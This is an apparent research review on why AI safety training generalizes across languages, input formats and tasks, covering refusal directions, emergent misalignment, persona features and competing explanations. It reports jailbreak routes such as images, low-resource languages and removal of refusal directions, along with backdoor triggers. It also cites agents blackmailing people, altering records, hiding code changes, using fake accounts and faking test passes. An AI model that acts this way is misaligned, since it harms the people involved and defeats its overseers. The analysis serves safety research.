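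When the harmful request was written inside an image, 58 to 69 percent of the harmful behavior that unlearning had suppressed came back across the three models. The models answered the requests, so they could evidently read them, and poor comprehension can't be the main cause. A model that had learned a general rule against helping with harm should apply it to any request it can read, including one in an image. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning had mostly changed how the models responded to familiar inputs and left the underlying knowledge in place.

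The researchers improved the transfer by training only the parts of the model that most affected its behavior on the other kind of input. In LLaVA, the rate on text after image training fell from 13.9 to 1.4 percent. Their method also reduced the success rate of requests written inside images from 19.2 percent to zero. The unlearning used only one kind of input, but the researchers needed a small set of examples of the other kind to find these parts. A developer would therefore have to know in advance which kinds of input to protect.

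Neither study tested speech. The results might resemble those for images, because many models also convert sound into representations that a language model can process, but the differences among the three image models are a reason not to assume so.

### Zero scores in newer models

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* in every model since Claude Opus 4.5. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. It attributed this to stories in which fictional AIs face the same kinds of scenarios and choose differently. According to Kutasov and colleagues, however, the stories were not specifically about such scenarios, which is why they are interesting as evidence of generalization.

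The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, so their scores don't show that safety training transfers to very different situations. Later models did not have that training, but the test has been public since 2025 and may have appeared in their pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because both were pretrained before Anthropic published the test. Newer models may also behave well because they identify the scenario as a likely test.

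Agents still misbehave outside the original scenarios. In a follow-up that looked for failures in simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. XenoSpectrum reported that Claude Mythos 5, a more recent model, used fake accounts to push malicious code. Blackmailing an employee and misusing accounts both exceed an agent's authority, so we would expect Anthropic's training to prevent both if it had taught a general respect for the limits of that authority.

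## Evidence inside models for shared representations

Behavior alone can't show whether a model has learned a general value, because a model with many separate habits could give the same answers. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for representations shared across languages and topics.

### What would count as an abstract value

An abstract value representation would be a single internal feature that responds to the same moral content across languages and topics and changes the model's behavior when researchers alter it. The toxic neurons in mGPT meet part of this standard because they affect several languages, but they promote obscene words, which is different from representing a value.

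At each point in a text, a model holds what it has computed so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 numbers. Suppose a much smaller model used only three, with these averages for sentences about cruelty and kindness:

| Invented activations | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | (5, 1, 2) | (4, 6, 2) |
| Kindness | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 6, 2) |

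In English, subtracting the kindness average from the cruelty average gives (4, 0, 0). This difference defines a direction, which here involves only the first number. The second number depends on the language. In Swahili, the first number is also higher for cruelty than for kindness, so a direction found using only English identifies cruelty there too.

That shows the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activation along the direction and watch what the model does. Suppose lowering the first number from 4 to 1 made the model approve of cruelty in Swahili, while an equally large change in a random direction had no effect. That would show that the model's moral judgments depend on this direction.

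The direction might still represent tone rather than cruelty if the sentences about cruelty were also angrier. A feature could also pass every test without explaining why safety training generalizes, because the training might have worked through something else.

### One refusal direction in 14 languages

The claim in the title of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) was about English.

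"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed one direction from each model's activations. When the researchers added that direction, the models refused harmless requests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the refusal direction found in English also works in other languages, using models from four families. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Suppressing the English direction made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the other languages. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, and suppressing the direction raised this to 87 percent.

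In three models, the researchers repeated the test with directions found in German, Chinese and Thai instead of English. With each direction, compliance approached or exceeded 90 percent in every language where the models normally refused. The directions were also roughly parallel. This is strong evidence that refusals in these languages depend on a shared signal.

### Why some languages are still less safe

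Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2 percent of harmful requests in English and 83 percent in Yoruba, which is puzzling if the signal is shared. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so that the signal is often too weak to cause a refusal.

The separation score is the silhouette score, which is higher when prompts are closer to others of their own kind than to prompts of the other kind. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with, then the separation score.

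| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has better separation than German even though the models are far less safe in Yoruba, so separation measured this way can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-14B came closer to the prediction. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports separation scores for that model of 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, and less than 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. The model complied with 5 percent of harmful requests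 in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, and 62 to 92 percent in the other three languages.

Harmful and harmless prompts can also be well separated inside a model while both groups fall short of the point at which it refuses. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found evidence of this in three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. Yet a harmfulness direction found in ten high-resource languages still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher on this direction than a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource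 ones, so fewer of them reached the level that normally goes with refusal.

The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove it. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from an average of 34 points to 54.5, without changing the models' weights. This result complicates the comprehension hypothesis, because some failures occur even when the model contains usable information about the harm.

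But in about two-thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, the method had correctly flagged the request and strengthened the direction, so a weak signal doesn't explain every failure. The test is also easier than it sounds because the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. A direction that detected dangerous topics, such as weapons, could separate them from the harmful prompts without representing harm. Harmless requests about dangerous topics would be a better test.

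How much of a model's internal representation of safety is shared across languages also depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared eight languages and found that safety-related features were geometrically entangled with features for the prompt's language in Llama and Qwen, but mostly separate from them in Gemma. Where they were entangled, altering the safety features could also change the language of the answer. A feature that affects safety in many languages may therefore not be independent of language.

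### Refusing without recognizing harm

A model can use the same mechanism to refuse many kinds of harmful requests without having a shared understanding of harm. The mechanism can work for every kind of request even if the model fails to recognize some kinds as harmful, in which case those requests won't trigger it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. When the refusal direction was strengthened instead, the model tended to refuse without reversing its judgment of whether the request was harmful, so it could refuse a request that it still represented as harmless.

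This may help explain why training on a reply about not understanding the question restored refusals in the one-example repairs. The training could have strengthened the refusal signal without teaching the model anything about harm. *HARC* (2026) tries to make models safer by training them to link the two directions more closely, which would be unnecessary if they were already the same.

A single refusal switch is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that found families of directions that can each control refusal. Refusal also depends on the character a model is playing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that strengthening a compliant persona sharply reduced refusals in two open models, even though the persona and refusal directions were far from opposite.

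### Persona features in GPT-4o

Comparing two groups of prompts can find only a contrast that researchers already have in mind. They don't have to choose a contrast in advance with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

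Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations while the model processed pretraining text. They used it to compare the model before and after the narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active, then narrowed those to the 10 with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also perfectly distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those they examined. Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

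The toxic persona feature became more active whatever the topic of the bad advice, so it meets the requirement to work across topics. It could explain why correct answers on an unrelated topic realigned the model so quickly, if those answers made a toxic character less likely. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test.

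Still, the researchers chose these ten features because they affected misalignment, so their effect on it is unsurprising. The features also control different kinds of misbehavior. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. This fits the varied profiles in the EMERGE benchmark better than a single switch between good and evil would. The result shows that bad behavior on many topics can have a common cause, but none of the ten features obviously represents a good value, so it is only indirect evidence that good behavior can have one too.

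The personas probably came from pretraining, because the sparse autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from OLMo 3 7B. Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and those early directions could still steer the finished chat model.

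### A persona subspace present before fine-tuning

OpenAI identified its features by looking at models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead looked for a shared structure before the harmful fine-tuning began, which makes it possible to test whether fine-tuning works through something the model already has.

Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf found a small set of directions, known as a subspace, separately for each of four topics. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. About 82 percent of their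 shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style, so the shared core did not just reflect tone.

The next table shows what happened when Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added it to the original model.

| Condition | Misaligned answers | Control with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% | – |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed | 0.0% | 27.5% |
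| Original model with the subspace added, highest usable strength | 45.4% | No misalignment |

Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the addition, and at least 98 percent of the answers stayed coherent. Together, these results are some of the best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects by using a general structure that already existed.

However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, with its score for that behavior falling from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all, which would explain why it learned neither the bad advice nor the broader misalignment.

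Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 52 percent). The subspace therefore seems more important for learning misalignment than for expressing it, although the second intervention may simply have been weaker.

Nadaf also left activations alone and instead prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along the subspace. Misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behavior even when training does not change the weights along it. There was a similar difference between what the toxic neurons could do and how DPO worked.

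The study used one model, a chat model that had gone through post-training. The model's subspace could have come from pretraining, like the directions in OLMo 3, or post-training could have created or sharpened it. Repeating the measurement on the base model would help settle this.

### Whether misaligned models share a circuit

Two models could represent misalignment in the same way but compute it with different parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each head's fine-tuned version pushed the original model toward misalignment.

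Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows how often the copies gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning topic | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
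| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across misaligned copies. Moving the heads' outputs from one copy to another reproduced 59 to 119 percent of their original effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

The three copies seem to use some of the same heads, but these heads aren't a complete circuit, because some misalignment remained in every case. Each percentage comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also started from the same model, in which these heads may already have determined what kind of advice it gave. Ranking the heads in a copy trained on good advice would show whether they matter for misalignment in particular or for almost any change in advice.

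### Moral values across topics and languages

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for values more directly than research on refusal and toxic personas does. It uses a psychological theory that divides morality into basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. It finds separate directions for these concerns, and altering the directions shifts a model's moral judgments.

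*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also measured the cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.26 between directions for different moral concerns and 0.013 between those for a matched set of concepts unrelated to morality. The OLMo models in this study therefore seem to have a small common moral component, with much larger differences between the individual concerns.

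*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides the result closest to an abstract value. It used English to find directions for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. These directions also shifted answers to a values questionnaire and to practical dilemmas in other languages, with only a moderate loss of effect. The result meets the requirements for language, topic and causal influence fairly well. It shows that researchers can make a model express a value in several languages, but it doesn't show that the value normally guides the model's behavior.

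*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral decisions in six languages with their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns, and found little evidence of a shared value structure. Concern about care did not significantly predict the decisions in any of the six languages. Models may still represent values in a shared way but rely on them inconsistently when making decisions.

Most of the intervention results in this area come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, many released in 2024. The main exception, GPT-4o, is also an older model. Larger, newer models might share more features between languages, or they might have room for more specialized ones.

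More fundamentally, none of these experiments follows a value through safety training. The low-rank gradients in the one-example repairs don't connect changes in a model's weights to a representation of harm either. Researchers could adapt Nadaf's method by training a base model on English refusals while removing its harmfulness direction from the activations. If the model still learned to refuse in English but no longer improved in Swahili, that direction would probably carry safety from English to Swahili. If the model also failed to learn in English, the experiment would have the same problem as Nadaf's.

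## Explanations tested against both successes and failures

A good explanation of why safety training generalizes should also explain why it often doesn't. Features shared across languages and topics aren't a sufficient explanation, because a model can have them and still help with crimes when asked in Yoruba.

Four earlier results can help test explanations of how safety training generalizes. DPO on English text reduced toxicity in many other languages. English-only refusal training left a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian. Rewarding good behavior in health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks. And Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of it in chat, didn't stop the model from blackmailing people when it had tools. These cases differ in model, data and training method, a problem that Domingues and colleagues also describe in research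 on emergent misalignment, so an explanation shouldn't be rejected just because it doesn't fit one of them.

### One trait brings others with it

To predict text well, a base model has to predict the people in it, which requires some representation of what they know and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of continuing a story about a man whose ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself. Marks et al. argue that pretraining gives a model many such characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. For a training example with input *x* and response *y*, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

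A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 98 percent chance of being careful and a 2 percent chance of being malicious. A careful programmer writes insecure code by mistake 5 percent of the time, and a malicious one writes it half the time. One insecure example raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to 17 percent, and a second raises it to 67 percent. If the user asked for insecure code, either character would write it, so the probability stays at 2 percent. This would explain why training on requested insecure code caused so little misalignment on ordinary questions.

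Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. One reason to agree is that it implies 6,000 insecure examples should leave almost no doubt about the character, yet GPT-4o trained on them gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of the questions researchers had chosen in advance.

Under this explanation, training a model on one trait should also bring out the traits that usually accompany it in text. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in pretraining data. Some of the evidence is unrelated to morality. After training on archaic bird names, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training data contained no examples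 of Pangolin doing so.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on questions about health, careers and cars. In one dataset an "evil" character answered the questions, and in the other the answers were merely incorrect. Training on the evil character's answers caused far more misalignment than training on the incorrect ones, which caused almost none.

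That comparison is limited evidence because the test counted malicious answers, which the evil answers resembled, but not answers that were only wrong. A more useful finding is that the evil models kept nearly all their general knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice reduced it. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require general damage to a model's abilities.

### Why training might find the broad rule

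Soligo and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A model can learn to give bad advice about everything more easily than about medicine alone, because the narrow behavior also requires it to leave its other answers unchanged. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broad solution also reaches a lower training error, is more stable and has more influence on the kind of text found in pretraining.

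*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the learning schedules tested produced a better-behaved model. This result fits this argument, although Zhang and colleagues note that all their runs may have ended up at the same solution.

The argument is compatible with persona selection. It explains why training would find a broad solution, and in the persona account, that solution is a character. Marks and colleagues similarly expect training to reuse the characters a model already has because this is easier than building new behavior from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes.

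But models can easily learn a narrow solution when the data clearly require one. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and had malicious answers. They also included the same questions without the trigger and with good answers. The models then showed the bad character strongly after the trigger and hardly at all without it. So models seem to learn the broad solution mainly when nothing in the data contradicts it.

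If this also holds for good behavior, safety training should generalize by default until some other part of training teaches an exception. Whether it does is far from certain, because Soligo and colleagues studied harmful training.

### Three explanations of where transfer stops

The comprehension hypothesis predicts that safety training transfers well to languages and formats that a model understands well, and that harm is greatest in those it understands only partly.

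The shallow-style explanation grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis and Qi and colleagues' work on the first few words of refusals. It predicts that training will change how answers sound and begin much more than it changes decisions that have no particular wording, such as whether to call a tool. Rao and colleagues extend the idea to bad behavior. They suggest that emergent misalignment and its reversal are brittle surface changes, because both were highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as answer length.

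The remaining explanation is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining wherever safety data are missing. Kutasov and colleagues favor this explanation for Claude 4's blackmail. Rao and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who argue that alignment is "elastic" and that larger models, and those trained on more data, tend more strongly to return to their pretraining.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes existing alignment. If this simply returned a model to its pretrained behavior, the misaligned model should go wrong on the same questions as its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 1,414 ordinary user questions and found an average correlation of 0.30 between their scores. The pretrained model's scores therefore account for only about 9 percent of the variation between questions, so the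 narrow data matter as well as pretraining.

Text outside the chat format tests the fallback explanation more directly. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message, the model treated them as part of a data file and produced more of the file instead of a poem, as a base model might.

Other results show that the effects of safety training extend well beyond chat. In one test, a user's message said the user would ask a harmless probability question if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability. Sonnet 4.5 also changed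 the subject every time it continued a plain document that had begun to give instructions for making anthrax.

These results do not easily fit a simple fallback account, because the model had little reason to see the tests as chats with an assistant. They also do not easily fit a strict persona account, because the model was predicting the user's words in the coin test.

### How the explanations fare

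| Explanation | Detoxification crossed languages | English refusals fell short in Slovenian | Health training reduced cheating in code | Chat training failed with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Fits loosely | Needs an extra assumption | Fits well | Needs an extra assumption |
| General solutions are easier | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Comprehension | Fits | Fits partly | No prediction | Fails |
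| Shallow style | Fits | Fits partly | Fails | Fits |
| Fallback to pretraining | Needs an extra assumption | Fits | Needs an extra assumption | Fits well |

Detoxification is the easiest case to explain, so it is the least informative. mGPT was a base model with no assistant character to refine, and its neurons that promote obscene words in several languages may explain the result almost entirely.

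The Slovenian failure is harder to explain. Persona selection and the argument about general solutions both predict that a model that refuses in English will refuse in Slovenian. Poor comprehension is a better explanation, because most of the problems were in languages with less text online. But it doesn't easily explain why the 70-billion-parameter model also gave harmful answers to 13.5 percent of requests in Slovak. Speakers of Slovak and Czech can largely understand each other, and Czech was in a group of languages that averaged only 1.5 percent.

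The larger model also did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one in these languages, although it presumably understood them better. The smaller model may have been too incompetent to do much harm, which would reconcile this result with the comprehension hypothesis. But almost any result would fit a hypothesis that predicts little harm at both high and low comprehension, unless researchers measure comprehension separately.

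The health result favors persona selection and general solutions. Jagadeesh and colleagues also show gains from health-only training on two other tests of cheating in code and on a test of blackmail. The comprehension explanation doesn't apply here, since there is no sign that the baseline misunderstood the tasks. The shallow-style account has trouble explaining the result because admitting that a task is impossible is a decision, not a way of phrasing one. Calling candor a style would broaden the term to include everything that counts as a value under the other explanations.

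Claude 4's blackmail is strong evidence against comprehension as an explanation. Models that chose blackmail often discussed it first. In one transcript published by Kutasov and colleagues, the model understood the problem well enough to acknowledge that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but it called this an ethical gray area and went ahead because the stakes were high.

Persona selection can explain the blackmail if the model was no longer playing the Assistant that safety training had shaped. This explanation has some independent support, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in a scenario had another name. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so a change of character isn't the full explanation.

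### Explanations that can fit anything

Persona selection and fallback to pretraining explain the results best when combined, but the combination is also hardest to refute because it can account for either outcome. If good behavior spreads, one can say that the good character has spread, and if it doesn't, that the model has fallen back on another character from pretraining. The "missing safety data" explanation is similarly hard to refute. Health conversations contain no coding tasks, so fallback should have predicted no improvement in code. One could explain the improvement by saying that the health data covered honesty and that honesty was what mattered, but only after seeing the result.

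Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviors that don't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests. The researchers attribute such behavior to limits or bugs in the underlying model that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. This is plausible, but it means that such behavior rarely counts as evidence against the theory. They say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

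The remedy is to identify the character before looking at the behavior. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. Models drifted away from the Assistant end of this axis in some emotional conversations and then behaved less like assistants. Researchers could measure this drift while a model reads the blackmail scenario. If the persona account is right, models that later blackmail someone should already have drifted, and finding them still firmly at the Assistant end would be evidence against it.

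Researchers could also test the argument about general solutions by training one model to refuse in every language and another to refuse only in English, then comparing how large a change to the weights each requires. If the English-only rule required a smaller change in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that would explain the failure in Slovenian.

### Whether the successes and failures really conflict

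Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks. Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motives of its own. The Slovenian failures were harmful compliance and the blackmail was agentic misalignment, so there is no strong reason to expect them to share a cause. Similarly, Rao and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave bad answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on StrongReject, a standard test of harmful requests. Differences between tasks don't explain everything, since English refusal training worked well in German but poorly in Slovenian on the same task.

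Averages and worst cases can also tell different stories about one model. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to only 5.1 percent of requests on average across 12 languages. But suppose a user tries the same request in all 12 languages. If each attempt had an independent 5.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − (1 − 0.051)¹² ≈ 0.47

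The real figure is probably lower, because a request that fails in one language is more likely to fail in the others. Still, a developer who wants a helpful product and one who worries about determined attackers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results. This difference in priorities resolves much of the conflict over languages, but it explains less about Claude 4, whose 22 percent rate in the honeypot scenarios was an average.

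Distance from the training data is perhaps the most natural explanation for why safety training generalizes in some cases and not in others. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, argues that "out-of-distribution" is too crude a category and compares the training data to an island. Suppose a network has learned to recognize forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is in a lake, with familiar examples on both sides. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because it is unfamiliar in only one respect. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is out at sea, because it is unfamiliar in several respects at once.

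At first glance, the results don't match this ordering. The Slovenian test changed only the language and kept the same categories of harm, so it was close to the training data, yet training partly failed there. Going from medical conversations to impossible coding tasks changed the topic, the format and the kind of misbehavior, but the training still helped.

Generalization may depend on how close the training and test questions are in the model's internal representations. Zhang and colleagues found that the more a test question's representation overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. They could also use a model's activations before the harmful training to predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how safe its answers were afterward. These results come from training on harmful data, but the same measurements would show whether a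 model represents an impossible coding task and a question about a dubious clinical trial more similarly than their subjects suggest.

The training method that looks best can also change with how far the test cases are from the training data. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that an ethical theory could work well on cases like those in training but badly on very different ones if pretraining text contains no well-developed character who holds it.

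The essay also recommends varying things that shouldn't matter. It cites a 2016 indoor-flight project in which varying the wall colors, lighting and furniture in a simulator greatly helped a system work in the real world. Adding unused tools to safety tasks, as Anthropic did, follows the same logic.

A model can also recognize harm but fail to act on that recognition. Some failures in low-resource languages seem to involve both steps, while Claude 4 mostly failed at the second. The baseline model also failed at the second step in one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' coding examples. When a user wanted a better classifier, it suggested returning a constant score and accurately described this as "bypassing model training and evaluation so the unit test passes". The model trained on good traits proposed building a real classifier.

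This distinction helps identify what went wrong, but it doesn't predict when training will transfer. The coding success and the blackmail failure both depended mainly on whether the model acted on what it recognized.

### The case for skepticism

Broad generalization from safety training would not necessarily be good, because whatever lets honesty spread from health to code can also let malice spread from code to marriage advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this, and they warn that methods for entrenching good personas could lock in bad ones. Su and colleagues' triggered models pose a further danger, because any test without the trigger would miss their bad character.

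Broad generalization also makes small mistakes in training more harmful. Suppose a developer tries to keep a system prompt secret by training the model to say that it doesn't know what the prompt contains. Marks and colleagues predict that this will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, while training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt will not. If they are right, rewarding a lie about the system prompt could also make the model less honest about medicine or money.

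The symmetry between good and bad examples isn't exact, at least in models that already have a lot of safety training. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good examples repaired behavior more evenly across tasks than bad examples had damaged it. But this advantage depends on the earlier safety training having worked, so it is of little help to a developer whose rewards were wrong from the start.

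Researchers may also be more likely to write papers about surprising successes. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the effect of health training surprised them at first and partly inspired their study. The result is probably not due to chance, because scores improved significantly on most of the tests outside health. But it may not be typical of other domains. Their trait data covered 12 domains, and health is the only one they report training on by itself. They also say that OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training and has seen models trained on a lot of it do especially well on alignment tests, so health may be an unusually favorable choice.

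Publication bias can favor failures too. A new benchmark attracts more attention if leading models do badly on it, and emergent misalignment became well known because it was unexpected. The published record probably contains too many striking successes and failures, and too few cases in which training carried over about as far as expected. Training separate models on law, education and each of OpenAI's other domains, and publishing every result, would give a much better idea of how far training usually carries over.
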